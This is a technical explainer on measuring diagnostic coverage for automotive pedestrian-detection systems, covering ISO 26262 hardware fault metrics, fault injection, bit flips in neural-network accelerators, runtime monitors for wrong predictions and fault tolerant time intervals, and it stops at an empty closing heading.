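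The overall score can hide new mistakes. Suppose the old network misses 200 of 10,000 pedestrians in the test set and the retrained one misses 150. The new network may recognise 90 people the old one missed but miss 40 the old one recognised. Engineers call each of these 40 new misses a negative flip. The team can only find them by comparing the two networks' results for each person, and it should then check which people the new network misses. Forty misses spread over all kinds of scenes may be acceptable given the 90 repairs. If 30 of them are children at bus stops, the update has fixed one dangerous weakness but introduced another.

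The umbrella pictures are no longer a fair test once the team has trained the network on them, because the network may have learned those particular pictures without learning about umbrellas in general. The team needs new pictures, with other people, streets and umbrellas, to find out whether the repair worked. If the team repeats this cycle many times with the same test set and always keeps the version with the best score, it gradually fits the network to that test set too.

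Retraining also weakens the statistical evidence. If the old network handled 30,000 encounters without a miss, the rule of three limited its miss rate to 1 in 10,000. Applied strictly, the rule gives no limit for the retrained network until the team tests it. The team can quickly rerun the recorded encounters to check whether the new network fails on any of them, but those encounters still contain no example of whatever was missing the first time.

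Salay and colleagues doubt that larger or better training sets alone can make the error rate acceptable where safety requirements are high, because the number of possible scenes grows too fast with each condition that can vary. They conclude that such systems also need ways to tolerate errors in operation, such as a second pedestrian detector with a different model and training data. Disagreement between the two detectors can signal a possible miss.

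## Diagnostic coverage of hardware faults

Engineers who design chips for cars already have a measure of how well runtime checks catch failures. Diagnostic coverage (DC) is the rate of the failures that the checks detect, divided by the total rate of the failures that matter:

DC = λ(detected) / λ(total)

Engineers state failure rates (λ) in FIT, the number of failures per billion hours of operation. If a part has a failure rate of 50 FIT and its checks detect failures that account for 45 FIT, the coverage is 90 per cent.

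### Which failures count

IEC 61508, the general standard for safety-related electronics, counts only dangerous failures in diagnostic coverage, as the definition quoted by Schneider Electric shows. The car industry's definition, given in Microchip's *Abbreviations and Definitions*, is the share of a hardware element's failure rate that safety mechanisms detect or control. This definition does not mention danger, and it includes errors that a mechanism corrects without raising an alarm.

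The choice of denominator can change the coverage figure. Suppose a chip has 100 FIT, of which 50 are harmless and 50 dangerous, and its checks catch 45 of the dangerous ones. Under IEC 61508, the coverage is 45/50, or 90 per cent. Efody's *Whose fault is it?* gives a formula for ISO 26262 that divides the uncaught dangerous failure rate by the whole component's failure rate, so the coverage is 1 − 5/100, or 95 per cent. Köhler and Bertsche's *Cyclisation of Safety Diagnoses* also discusses ISO 26262 but divides by the dangerous failures alone. A buyer who reads "95 per cent" in a chip's data sheet therefore needs to know which denominator the supplier used.

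IEC 61508 calls the higher figure the safe failure fraction, a term listed in Techniques de l'Ingénieur's *Glossary*. It is the sum of harmless failures and detected dangerous failures, divided by all failures.

### Low, medium and high coverage

Most teams start with Annex D of ISO 26262's hardware part, which lists common diagnostic techniques and assigns each a level of coverage, rather than measure the coverage of every check from scratch. According to *汽车电子功能安全标准ISO26262解析(七)*, a Chinese engineering blog, the levels are 60 per cent (low), 90 per cent (medium) and 99 per cent (high). The contents list in ISO (2011) marks this annex as informative, meaning that it offers guidance, while the annex that defines the metrics is binding.

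Microchip's *Safety Mechanisms Grouped by Technique References* shows what kind of technique belongs at each level:

- **Low:** software periodically reads a chip's registers or senses the state of a pin. This finds only faults that disturb the values it reads.
- **Medium:** the sender adds check bits to a digital signal, and the receiver tests whether they still match. This finds most corruption of that signal, but not a wrong value that the sender has encoded correctly.
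- **High:** the system sends a known test pattern through a circuit and compares the output with the expected one.

A coverage claim taken from the annex is based on the technique's reputation, so the team must still show that its own implementation works as well. This matters most at the high coverage level, where a check that catches 98 per cent of failures instead of the expected 99 lets twice as many through.

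### An FMEDA for the camera's processor

An FMEDA (failure modes, effects and diagnostic analysis) is an FMEA with failure rates and diagnostic coverage added. Suppose the chip that runs the pedestrian detector has a failure rate of 100 FIT. An error-correcting code protects its memory, and self-tests check its logic. For simplicity, assume that any fault in the chip could by itself stop the car from braking for a pedestrian.

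| Part | Failure rate | Diagnostic coverage | Undetected (residual) rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | 60 FIT | 99% | 0.6 FIT |
| Logic | 40 FIT | 90% | 4.0 FIT |
| Whole chip | 100 FIT | 95.4% | 4.6 FIT |

The logic causes 40 per cent of the failures but 87 per cent of the undetected ones.

ISO 26262 uses the last column to calculate a single-point fault metric. A single-point fault leads directly to the hazard and is not covered by any safety mechanism. A residual fault escapes a mechanism meant to catch it. The metric is 1 minus the ratio of the combined rate of both to the total rate, so here it is 1 − 4.6/100, or 95.4 per cent.

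The required single-point fault metric depends on the Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), which runs from A to D, with D the strictest. Engineers derive the level from how badly a failure could hurt someone, how often the car is in a situation where that could happen, and how well the people involved could still avoid the harm. The standard's targets are 90 per cent for ASIL B, 97 per cent for C and 99 per cent for D. The chip meets only the target for B.

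Better memory protection would not be enough to reach ASIL C, because the logic's 4 FIT would limit the metric to 96 per cent even with perfect memory. The team has to raise the logic's coverage from 90 to 94 per cent for ASIL C, and to 99 per cent for ASIL D.

The metric can also improve while the residual failure rate gets worse. If the team adds memory with another 100 FIT, also at 99 per cent coverage, the residual rate rises to 5.6 FIT. But the total rises to 200 FIT, so the metric reaches 97.2 per cent and the chip meets the target for C. ISO 26262 therefore also limits the absolute rate at which random hardware failures lead to the hazard. *Quantified Fault Tree Techniques for Calculating Hardware Fault Metrics* (In Compliance, 2016) gives the limits as 10 FIT for ASIL D and 100 FIT for C, with 100 FIT recommended for B. The original chip's 4.6 FIT is within all of these limits, but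 failures in the camera and the brake electronics count towards the same limit.

The inputs need as much scrutiny as the arithmetic. An FMEDA spreadsheet that Texas Instruments (2021) supplies for a car communication chip lets the customer set the geographical location, the operational profile and the share of failures counted as safe. If the team in the example argues that half of the logic's faults are harmless, the logic's residual rate falls to 2 FIT and the metric rises to 97.4 per cent, which is enough for ASIL C even though the chip has not changed.

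### A failed monitor that nobody notices

A circuit that checks for faults can itself fail. If a comparator, which checks whether two results match, gets stuck at "equal", the car drives normally and no warning light comes on. But the comparator will not detect a second fault in the part it should be checking. The stuck comparator is a latent fault, one that neither a safety mechanism nor the driver notices within a set period and that is dangerous only in combination with another fault.

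*In Compliance* works through an example from electric power steering. Failures in the circuit that drives the steering motor can turn the wheel without a command, at a rate of 28 FIT. A check on the motor current covers 90 per cent of these failures by opening a relay that cuts the power. The other 10 per cent, 2.8 FIT, are residual. The covered 25.2 FIT are harmless only while the relay works, so a second check tests the relay each time the driver starts the car.

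If the relay fails at 50 FIT and nobody tests it during a service life of 9,500 hours, the rate at which the relay fails first and the motor circuit second is about 0.006 FIT, far below the residual 2.8 FIT. This estimate assumes that the relay worked on the first day and that the two failures are independent. In Compliance warns that analysts tend to believe failures are independent where an objective look would find a correlation. For example, a single voltage surge could weld the relay shut and destroy the motor circuit.

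The latent-fault metric is the share of faults that are not latent, after single-point and residual faults are excluded. The minimum targets are 60 per cent for ASIL B, 80 for C and 90 for D. Suppose all 60 FIT of the camera chip's memory faults are permanent, and the error-correcting code repairs the data each time the processor reads a damaged cell but does not report the repair. The 59.4 FIT of covered faults then go unnoticed and leave the affected words with less protection against a second fault. If the mechanisms report all other covered faults, the metric is 1 − 59.4/95.4, or 38 per cent, which is below the ASIL B target. If the code also logs each repair and the car warns the driver when the same cell fails repeatedly, the same faults count as detected. Efody notes that the standard does not require this metric for transient faults, such as a bit that flips once and is correct again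 after the next write.

Machinery standards handle failed diagnostics differently. Analog Devices reports that ISO 13849 assumes the diagnostics' dangerous failure rate is at most half that of the safety function. IEC 62061 requires the diagnostics either to meet the same failure limit as the safety function or to be tested every two years.

### Measuring coverage by fault injection

To check a coverage claim, engineers deliberately cause faults and count how many the mechanisms catch. Efody describes the usual procedure for transient faults. A program simulates the chip running a normal task, picks a signal and a clock cycle at random, and flips that bit. It then compares the safety-critical signals with those from a run without the fault. If the flip disappears before it reaches them, it is harmless. If it reaches them and no mechanism stops it, it counts as a single-point or residual fault.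 If the simulation ends before either happens, engineers usually treat the flip as harmful.

A complex chip has too many combinations of signal and cycle to test them all, so the team estimates the metric from a sample of injected faults. If a share p of N injected faults gets through, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/N). Suppose 35 of 1,000 faults get through, so the estimated metric is 96.5 per cent. The range within two standard errors is 95.3 to 97.7 per cent, and the team can't tell whether the chip meets the 97 per cent target. With 10,000 faults and the same share, the range shrinks to 96.1 to 96.9 per cent, and the chip clearly misses the target. The sample also has to reflect the failure rates, so in the camera's processor, 60 of every 100 injected faults should be in the memory.

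*RISC-V Functional Safety for Autonomous Automotive Systems* (2026) proposes to save effort with a learning program that chooses each new fault by its expected gain in coverage. This may find weak spots sooner, but the chosen faults are not a random sample, so the share that the mechanisms catch doesn't directly measure diagnostic coverage.

Simulation also has to resemble the real chip. *Analysis of Single Event Induced Bit Faults in a Deep Neural Network* (2025) explains that particle-beam tests represent real conditions more accurately than simulation but reveal little about how a fault spreads inside the chip, which a simulation can follow step by step. Programmable chips are a common compromise, but *Characterizing the Fault Response of the Intel Neural Compute Stick 2* (2026) cautions that fault rates measured on them do not apply directly to finished accelerators.

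### What the percentage depends on

A coverage figure applies to a particular list of fault types. Many studies of neural networks inject single-bit flips, among them *TreeFI* (2026), which groups a network's values by how strongly a flip would change them. *Mitigating multiple single-event upsets during deep neural network inference using fault-aware training* (2025) injects several separate flips at once, but only into the arithmetic circuits, and assumes that other hardware protects the control circuits. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026) casts doubt on such lists with more than three million simulator hours of fault injection into the individual logic gates of a graphics processor. Single-bit flips were a minority of the resulting bit-flip errors, and some faults produced zeros, infinities or invalid numbers instead.

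A check can perform very well on the listed faults and fail on others. *Syndrome Decoding for Silent Data Corruption in Quantized Integer GPU Arithmetic* (2026) tested a checksum for the arithmetic that neural networks use. The checksum caught the single-bit flip in all 20 trials, but it caught nothing in the 10 trials where the injected errors were confined to one row of the result. Even the 20 successes are weak evidence, since they are compatible with a miss rate of up to 14 per cent at 95 per cent confidence.

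The failure rates must also be stable. Köhler and Bertsche assume a constant rate for each part, and a chip's overall coverage is an average weighted by these rates. If the camera processor's logic fails twice as often as the team expected, the single-point fault metric drops from 95.4 to 93.9 per cent, even though each check works as well as before. In Compliance adds that data on component reliability vary widely.

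Finally, someone has to know the correct output. For a permanent fault or a flipped bit, this is the output the intact chip would have produced. It is simple to determine in fault injection, because the program has the results of the fault-free run.

### Bit flips in a chip that runs a neural network

Most bit flips in an accelerator chip change nothing important, but a few are severe. *Safe-NEureka* (2026) presents an accelerator design for satellites and tests it in simulation, injecting 100,000 faults per scenario while it runs small network layers. The share of faults that led to an incorrect result was 6.5 to 7.6 per cent without protection and 0.20 to 0.25 per cent with redundant hardware in use.

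Redundancy thus removed about 96 per cent of the harmful cases, which would fall short of the "high" level in Annex D. Counting the remaining harmful cases as a share of all injected faults instead gives a coverage of about 99.8 per cent, which would exceed that level.

A wrong number in one layer may not change the network's output. But for complete object detectors, *Hardware faults that matter* (2022) found that a single flipped bit could create more than 100 false objects in an image or remove up to about 90 per cent of the correctly detected ones. These are worst cases, but losing 90 per cent of the pedestrians on a crossing would be as dangerous as a dead camera and harder to notice.

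A range check is cheaper than duplicate hardware. Developers run the network on many normal images and record the smallest and largest values in each layer. During driving, the check raises an alarm when a value falls outside these limits, or replaces it with the nearest permitted value. Geissler, Qutub and colleagues (2021) tried this on a network that classifies vehicles in traffic-camera images, and in *Towards a Safety Case for Hardware Fault Tolerance in Convolutional Neural Networks* they judged it a highly reliable detector of harmful bit flips.

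Range checking works well because the most damaging flips often produce enormous numbers. In a common 32-bit format, flipping the highest exponent bit turns 0.5 into about 1.7 × 10³⁸, which any range check would catch. But the same flip turns 3.0 into almost exactly zero, a normal value in most layers, so the check misses the error even if the 3.0 was part of the network's evidence for a pedestrian.

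Coverage can also vary from bit to bit within one number. *SANAI* (2026) hides check information in a network's learned weights to protect them against deliberate bit flips. One of its two designs caught every flip of the second-highest bit and half of the flips of the next bit down. It missed most flips of the lowest bits, but these barely changed the weights and did not harm accuracy. An average over all eight bits would therefore understate how well this design protects against random faults. The average also does not predict protection against an attacker, who chooses which bit to flip.

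### Every check passes and the pedestrian is still missing

A network can miss a woman under an umbrella even when the chip is working correctly. In that case, the weights in memory are intact, so the error-correcting code has nothing to repair. Two copies of the logic calculate the same numbers, so the comparator reports a match. All values are within their usual ranges.

Fault injection can't expose this miss either, because it compares the network's output with the fault-free run, where the output is already "empty road". A bit flip that leaves the list empty therefore counts as harmless, while one that happened to make the network report the woman would count as a failure. Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan (2023) point out in *Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception (via the Lens of Formal Methods)* that on the road there is no correct answer to compare with.

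If 100,000 cars each drive 500 hours a year, a residual rate of 4.6 FIT means about one undetected chip failure every four years. If each car has one encounter a week and the umbrella weakness causes 1 miss in 10,000 encounters, the same fleet misses about 520 people a year with working chips. None of these misses would appear in the chip's FMEDA. The draft of the next edition of ISO 26262's hardware part, for which ISO (2026) opened the ballot in October, states that it does not address the "nominal performance" of electronic systems.

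## Diagnostic coverage when the failure is a wrong prediction

The FMEDA doesn't count cases where the network misses a pedestrian while the chip is working correctly, so the team wants a separate coverage figure for them. It improves its runtime monitor, collects 100 test scenes in which the network misses someone, and replays them. The monitor raises an alarm in 90 of them. The team concludes that the monitor's diagnostic coverage is 90 per cent, which is the medium level in ISO 26262's annex on hardware.

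Yang and Wang (2025) similarly argue in *Taming Silent Failures* that a monitor that checks a neural network's detections can provide "the necessary diagnostic coverage" under ISO 26262. They tested one on a pedestrian detector in a driving simulator. Once the network had classified an object within 30 metres ahead as a pedestrian, the monitor required the network to keep detecting it with a confidence score above 0.8 in at least 90 per cent of the images. In 100 difficult scenarios with rain, fog, glare or partly hidden pedestrians, the network failed the safety requirement 31 times without any error signal. The monitor caught 29 of these failures, or 93.5 per cent.

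The 93.5 per cent is a useful test result. To treat it as diagnostic coverage in the hardware sense, however, a team has to assume four things:

- The network's errors have a stable rate and a stable mix of causes.
- The errors in the test represent the errors on the road.
- The monitor does not fail on the same inputs as the network.
- The errors that the monitor catches are the harmful ones.

Engineers can often use failure-rate data and fault injection to defend similar assumptions about random chip faults, but all four assumptions can be wrong for a neural network.

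### The rate and mix of errors change

The monitor's coverage, like a chip's, is an average weighted by how often each kind of error occurs. Suppose glare caused 90 of the team's 100 misses and umbrellas caused 10, and the monitor caught 86 of the glare misses but only 4 of the umbrella misses. In a rainy month, when half of all misses involve umbrellas, its coverage would fall from 90 per cent to about 68 per cent.

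*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger drop. The paper's network finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. It made an error on 20 per cent of 2,212 synthetic test images, which showed 79 runways that were not in its training data. One of the paper's monitors raises an alarm if any of the network's internal values is outside the range recorded during correct detections in training. It caught about 20 per cent of the errors.

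Adding strong random noise to the same images raised the network's error rate to 82 per cent and reduced the share of errors that the monitor caught to about 6 per cent. Errors without an alarm therefore rose from 16 to 77 per cent of all images, although the network and the monitor had not changed. A single coverage figure would have been most misleading under strong noise, when the aircraft most needed the monitor.

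Results also vary between tasks. *ReAP* (2026) tested monitors on real robots and reported their balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of failed runs that trigger an alarm and the share of successful runs that do not. Guessing scores 0.5. The paper's own monitor scored 0.71 on folding cloth, 0.80 on picking up cubes and 0.90 on stacking plates. A competing method scored 0.80 on the cubes but only 0.51 on the cloth, so an engineer could have inferred almost nothing about its performance on cloth from its result on cubes.

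### Errors in a test differ from errors on the road

The team needs many errors to test its monitor, but a good network makes few, and how the team collects them can decide the result. Suppose cars send images back only when the monitor raises an alarm, and people then confirm that the network failed to detect a person in 100 of them. The monitor's measured coverage is 100%, whatever its true coverage, because the team never receives the misses that raised no alarm.

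Another common method is to distort ordinary images with noise, blur or artificial fog until the network fails. This favours monitors that detect unusual images. The photograph of the woman under the umbrella may be sharp and well exposed, so a monitor that catches every distorted image can still accept it.

Many monitors perform out-of-distribution detection, which means they look for images unlike the training data. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) explains why this is a different task from finding wrong outputs. A network can be right about an unfamiliar image because it has learned something general, and it can be wrong about an image that closely resembles its training data. One network in the paper misclassified 127 of the 50,000 images it was trained on.

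They give an example that shows how far apart the two tasks can be. An image classifier was right on 93.7 per cent of ordinary test images and on 80.4 per cent of the same images after a program doubled their brightness. Suppose the brightened images count as unfamiliar, and a perfect detector of unfamiliar images checks equal numbers of both kinds. For every 100 images of each kind:

| | Right | Wrong | Detector's decision |
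|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary images | 93.7 | 6.3 | Accepts all |
| Brightened images | 80.4 | 19.6 | Rejects all |

The detector makes no mistakes at its own task, but it catches only 19.6 of the 25.9 errors (76 per cent) and rejects 80.4 correct outputs. It is also unclear why an image should count as unfamiliar once its brightness is doubled. A different threshold would change the detector's score even if the network's answers stayed the same.

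Guérin and colleagues tested this idea in 54 combinations of networks and image sets. They knew which images came from outside the training distribution, so they could simulate a perfect detector of unfamiliar images. The easiest images for this detector show objects that the network was not trained to recognise, because the network's answer is always wrong. Even with these images, the detector missed more than 7 per cent of the network's errors in most combinations. It missed a larger share when the unfamiliar images were altered versions of ordinary ones or deliberate attacks. They conclude that researchers should test monitors on how well they reject wrong outputs, a task they call out-of-model-scope detection. A model's scope is the set of inputs on which it is correct.

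In the runway study, one monitor that rejected unfamiliar images also rejected many that the network got right. It checked each image's brightness, colour saturation, amount of edges and entropy (a measure of how varied the pixels are). In the thickest artificial fog, the network was still right on 71 per cent of the images, but the monitor rejected about 95 per cent of all images. Under the strongest noise, it rejected every image and so caught 100 per cent of the errors. A coverage figure therefore means little without the false-alarm rate, because a monitor that always raises an alarm has perfect coverage but is useless in a car.

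### Network and monitor can share a blind spot

A simple monitor might raise an alarm whenever the network's confidence is low, but it would miss wrong predictions made with high confidence. Cheng and colleagues trained a network to recognise handwritten digits and then showed it 10,000 pictures of clothing. The network assigned a probability of at least 0.95 to some digit in about 4,000 of them. A monitor that accepts any answer with a probability of at least 0.95 would have accepted all of these.

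*Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) proposes checking whether the internal features that the network's output normally depends on are present. An image can look valid and produce a confident answer even when those features are absent. The check could expose some confident mistakes, but not those in which the usual features are present and the network still gives the wrong answer.

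A second pedestrian detector seems more independent, but the team cannot work out from its miss rate alone how many of the first network's misses it will catch. Suppose that out of 1,000 pedestrians the first network misses 40 and the second detector misses 50. If the misses were independent, the second detector would miss 5 per cent of those 40 and catch the other 38. But darkness, umbrellas and parked cars make people hard for both detectors to see. If both miss the same 30 people, the second detector catches only 10 of the 40, or 25 per cent. The team can find the actual percentage only by counting the shared misses.

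Other sensors help because they respond to different properties of the scene. Antonante, Nilsen and Carlone (2022), in *Monitoring of Perception Systems*, tested this on Baidu's Apollo driving software in a simulator. Camera, radar and LiDAR, which measures distance with laser light, each produced a list of obstacles, and a fusion program combined them. Eighteen tests compared these lists in pairs for differences in the number, position or type of obstacles. The researchers collected 1,650 samples and kept 165 for the final test. Most of the methods for interpreting the 18 results detected more than 80 per cent of the faults, and more than 90 per cent of their alarms were correct. The simple rule of raising an alarm as soon as any test failed was good enough for detection.

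These figures come from difficult scenarios the researchers designed, including a pedestrian behind a parked truck and an overturned lorry. The software ran the tests every 0.3 seconds, so the 165 samples are not independent.

In another scenario, a deer crossed the road. The radar detected it and the camera did not, so the monitor raised an alarm. The deer then left the radar's field of view, and neither the camera nor the LiDAR detected it. Their lists agreed, so the alarm stopped while the deer was still in front of the car. The alarm resumed when the radar could detect the deer again.

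*Monitoring and Diagnosability of Perception Systems* (Antonante, Spivak and Carlone, 2020) describes the limit of such comparisons mathematically, adapting a result about computers whose processors test each other. A system needs at least 2t + 1 modules to guarantee that the tests identify every faulty module when up to t are faulty. With a camera and a radar, a disagreement shows that something is wrong but not which sensor is at fault. With three sensors, the system may be able to identify one faulty sensor, but two that miss the same woman can outvote the one that detects her. The team could make the car brake at every disagreement instead, but then a false detection by any one sensor would stop it. If all three sensors miss her, there is no disagreement to detect.

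The two failures that Yang and Wang's monitor missed were also of this kind. The network had classified a pedestrian as another object, such as a statue, with high confidence, and the monitor's rule checked only confidence and consistency. Yang and Wang suggest adding a rule against labelling a real pedestrian as a statue, but a monitor in a car cannot apply it without already having a way to identify real pedestrians. The original rule has a similar gap. The monitor flagged the failure when glare hid a pedestrian whom the network had already detected, but if the network misses someone from the first image onwards, as it did the woman under the umbrella, there is no earlier detection to compare with.

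### Many errors are harmless

Suppose 80 of the team's 100 misses involve people standing on the pavement and 20 involve people in the car's path. The monitor catches 79 of the 80 and 11 of the 20. It therefore catches 90 per cent of the misses, but only 55 per cent of those that could end in a collision.

The lead author of the paper on unfamiliar images also proposed a way to measure this difference. Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, give every test input two scores: one for how safe the outcome is and one for how well the system carries out its task. They then calculate three averages over the whole test set:

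- **Safety gain (SG):** the safety score with the monitor minus the score without it.
- **Residual hazard (RH):** the safety score that a perfect network would achieve minus the score with the monitor.
- **Availability cost (AC):** the task score without the monitor minus the score with it.

SG and RH add up to the hazard of the network without a monitor, so the monitor removes a fraction SG / (SG + RH) of that hazard.

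In the simplest scoring, the safety score is 0 if the network is wrong and the monitor does not reject the output, and 1 otherwise. SG is then the share of inputs with a caught error, RH the share with an uncaught error, and AC the share on which the monitor rejects a correct output. Dario and colleagues scored their runway monitors this way. On the ordinary test images, three monitors together had an SG of 0.097 and an RH of 0.105, which means they caught 48 per cent of the errors. They also wrongly rejected 31 per cent of all images (an AC of 0.311). Dario and colleagues conclude that, with these monitors, the system is available too rarely for safety-critical use.

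This scoring treats every error as equally bad. Guerin and colleagues compared it with an accident-based score in a simulated emergency-braking system much like the running example. A pedestrian stepped out from between parked cars in 53 runs with different image disturbances, such as smoke, rain and sun flare. The monitor stopped the car if image contrast was too low or detected objects appeared too suddenly to be plausible.

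| What the score counts | SG | RH | Share of hazard removed | AC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors of the pedestrian detector | 0.187 | 0.060 | 76% | 0.065 |
| Accidents, and the time the car keeps moving | 0.075 | 0.075 | 50% | 0.800 |

The monitor is the same in both rows. It flagged three quarters of the detector's errors but prevented only half of the accidents. The loss of availability differs even more between the rows because an alarm stopped the car for the rest of the run, so one false alarm near the start meant losing almost the whole drive. The simulation also assumed that the car stops instantly, so some alarms that prevented an accident here might come too late for a real car.

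A false alarm can be dangerous. In another experiment, Guerin and colleagues monitored a drone that chooses an emergency landing zone from an aerial image. The monitor removed about 80 per cent of the hazard when measured by the unsafe zones it rejected, but about 34 per cent when measured by where the drone landed. The monitor sometimes rejected a good zone when no other was available, and the drone then had to open its parachute wherever it was. An unnecessary emergency stop in front of a lorry could be just as harmful, so the team should subtract such cases from the monitor's safety gain.

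### A coverage figure that the team can defend

Hardware coverage also assumes a particular list of fault types and particular failure rates, and engineers can use the figure because they state both. The team can produce a similarly usable figure for wrong predictions if it states where the figure applies, gives more weight to harmful errors and reports the uncertainty. The figure will still be weaker than one for a chip, because nobody can list every scene a camera might capture and draw a random sample from the list.

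**Operating domain.** The team first describes the conditions that the figure covers, which safety engineers call the operational design domain. An example is town streets at up to 50 km/h, by day and at dusk, in dry weather or rain. The car must also detect when it leaves the domain, which may be difficult. In the runway study, the domain required clear daylight and good weather, but the images had no weather data, so the monitor could check only the aircraft's position and angle. When Dario and colleagues applied this check to the training set, only 64 per cent of the images were inside the domain.

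**Weighting by harm.** The team then divides the domain into conditions and estimates two numbers for each: the rate r of harmful misses and the share c of them that the monitor catches. The coverage for the whole domain is:

C = (r₁c₁ + r₂c₂ + …) / (r₁ + r₂ + …)

Suppose glare causes 60 harmful misses per million encounters and umbrellas cause 50. If the monitor catches harmful misses at the same rates as in the team's test (86 of 90 with glare and 4 of 10 with umbrellas), C is about 70 per cent. The original 90 per cent was too high because umbrellas caused only a tenth of the misses in the test but cause almost half of the harmful misses on the road. If some misses are likely to kill and others to bruise, the team can also multiply each rate of harmful misses by a severity weight.

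**Uncertainty.** Even if all 100 misses were harmful, independent and representative, catching 90 of them would not establish 90 per cent coverage. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 82 to 95 per cent. If true coverage were at the lower end, the monitor would catch 90 or more out of 100 only 2.5 per cent of the time, and at the upper end it would catch 90 or fewer equally rarely. At the lower end, it would let through about 18 per cent of harmful misses, almost twice as many as the team claims.

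Estimates from small groups are much less certain. For 4 catches out of 10 umbrella misses, the interval is about 12 to 74 per cent. This uncertainty alone could put C between 58 and 86 per cent, so the team would learn more from further umbrella scenes than from further glare scenes. The same calculation gives about 79 to 99 per cent for Yang and Wang's 29 out of 31. In the braking experiment, about 8 of the 53 runs had an accident without the monitor, and the monitor prevented about 4 of these. The interval for 4 out of 8 is 16 to 84 per cent.

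A team that wants to claim a minimum coverage can calculate how many harmful misses it must test the monitor on. The calculation is the one behind the rule of three, but each test case is a miss by the network rather than an encounter with a pedestrian. To claim at least 99 per cent coverage with 95 per cent confidence, the team needs 299 independent misses, and the monitor must catch them all.

| Minimum coverage claimed, with 95% confidence | Harmful misses needed if the monitor catches all | If it fails to catch one |
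|---|---|---|
| 60% | 6 | 10 |
| 90% | 29 | 46 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 |

At 110 harmful misses per million encounters, the team would need about 2.7 million encounters to collect 299 of them. Improving the network makes the monitor's coverage harder to measure, because halving the miss rate doubles the number of encounters needed to about 5.4 million. Staged umbrella scenes are faster, since about 600 of them would produce 300 misses, but they would support the claim only for similar scenes.

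**False alarms.** The report on a monitor also needs to give an upper limit on the rate of false alarms. Yang and Wang's monitor raised none in 100 ordinary scenarios, and they calculate that the true rate could be as high as 3.6 per cent. At that rate, a car that meets 20 such scenarios a day would brake unnecessarily about five times a week. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robotics research, recommends that evaluations consider missed failures, false alarms, the time between an alarm and the failure, and the cost of intervening.

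Without these details, published figures are hard to compare. The 94 per cent from Yang and Wang is based on simulated drives in which the network broke a rule. The 76 per cent from the braking experiment is based on errors in images. In the runway study, which reported 48 per cent, errors also included boxes that overlapped the true runway too little, because Dario and colleagues required a closer match than usual. These figures may differ more because the studies counted different things than because some monitors are better.

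The coverage figure also no longer holds when the network changes. Guerin and colleagues warn that their metrics describe a monitor only for one model and one operating domain. If the team retrains the network on umbrellas, the misses that are easy to catch may disappear, leaving a higher proportion that the monitor cannot catch. Coverage would then fall even though the car has become safer, so the team should report the rate of uncaught harmful misses next to the percentage. In the example, if retraining removes 40 of the 50 umbrella misses and the monitor catches none of the remaining 10, coverage for umbrellas falls from 40 per cent to zero, but the rate of uncaught harmful misses falls from about 33 to about 13 per million encounters.

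## The fault tolerant time interval: how long detection and reaction may take

An alarm can count toward a coverage figure even if it comes too late to prevent an accident. Cheng and colleagues describe this problem for a camera that delivers 10 images a second, like the one in the example. The network starts to miss an object at time t, the monitor detects this at time t + Δ, and the car then brakes as hard as it can. The car keeps moving during Δ, so if Δ is too long, braking cannot prevent a collision.

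Engineers who work with ISO 26262 use four intervals to limit this delay:

- **Fault tolerant time interval (FTTI):** the shortest time from the occurrence of a fault to a possible hazardous event, if no safety mechanism acts.
- **Fault detection time interval (FDTI):** the time from the occurrence of the fault to its detection.
- **Fault reaction time interval (FRTI):** the time from detection until the system reaches a safe state.
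- **Fault handling time interval (FHTI):** the detection time plus the reaction time.

*Centralization potential of automotive E/E architectures* (2024) explains that the fault handling time interval (FHTI) must be shorter than the fault tolerant time interval (FTTI). Otherwise, according to Köhler and Bertsche, the team can't count a safety mechanism as effective, however many faults it detects. In their example, a car can tolerate a loss of power steering for up to 100 ms, so a check on the battery that supplies the steering has to detect a fault and trigger the reaction within that time. One common check calculates the battery's internal resistance from a strong pulse of current. The car usually produces such a pulse only when the engine starts, so this check may not run again during the drive.

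### Adding up the delays

A check that runs every 100 ms can take almost 100 ms to notice a fault that occurs just after a run. Transmitting and processing the signals takes more time. *A Multilayered Security Infrastructure for Connected Vehicles* (2023) measured these delays for attacks on a car's network. The detector assessed the video stream every 100 ms but took up to 247 ms to detect an attack. Reacting through a remote server took up to another 504 ms for the exchange with the server and up to 1,710 ms to start replacement software. The three maximums total about 2.5 s, in which a car at 50 km/h travels 34 m.

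According to *Centralization potential*, spreading a function over many components increases these delays. A central computer can shorten them but is also a single point of failure. Analog Devices' *The Importance of Time* adds that engineers must sum the maximum guaranteed times, and that the standard for industrial safety networks accepts measurements only as a plausibility check on this calculation. A maximum time is hard to guarantee for a monitor that shares a processor with the neural network it checks, because the monitor's running time may depend on how busy the processor is.

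### Process safety time

IEC 61508 has a similar limit called process safety time. Texas Instruments (2023) equates the two only loosely in a safety manual for car microcontrollers, and the wording of IEC 61508 itself varies. In the definition that Analog Devices quotes from part 4 of the standard, the interval ends when the protective action must be complete. In *Process Safety Time*, a glossary entry from the industrial equipment users' association EEMUA that cites part 2, the interval ends when the hazardous event occurs. A car collision happens well after the last moment at which braking could have prevented it, so a team has to decide which moment ends the interval.

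With a robot, engineers can set the process safety time by choosing a distance. Machine safety standards generally assume that a person walks at 1.6 m/s. If a robot without a cage needs 0.5 s to detect someone and stop, that person covers 0.8 m in that time. The robot's scanner must therefore detect people at least 0.8 m away, plus the distance the robot moves.

### The correction in the FMEA handbook

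The first printing of the AIAG and VDA FMEA handbook mixed up the definitions of the fault handling and fault tolerant time intervals. It defined the handling interval as the time between the fault and the hazard, and as the "maximum time span" of malfunctioning behaviour before a hazardous event. In June 2020 AIAG changed "handling" to "tolerant" and "maximum" to "minimum".

Both changes affect the result of an analysis. The original text also required monitoring and response to occur within the fault handling time interval. But that interval is the time monitoring and response take, so every monitor would pass, however slow. The corrected text compares them with the FTTI and gives the worst monitoring rating to a monitor that exceeds it. The word "minimum" matters because the time available differs between scenes, and a monitor designed for the longest time would be too late in all the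 others.

### How to find the interval

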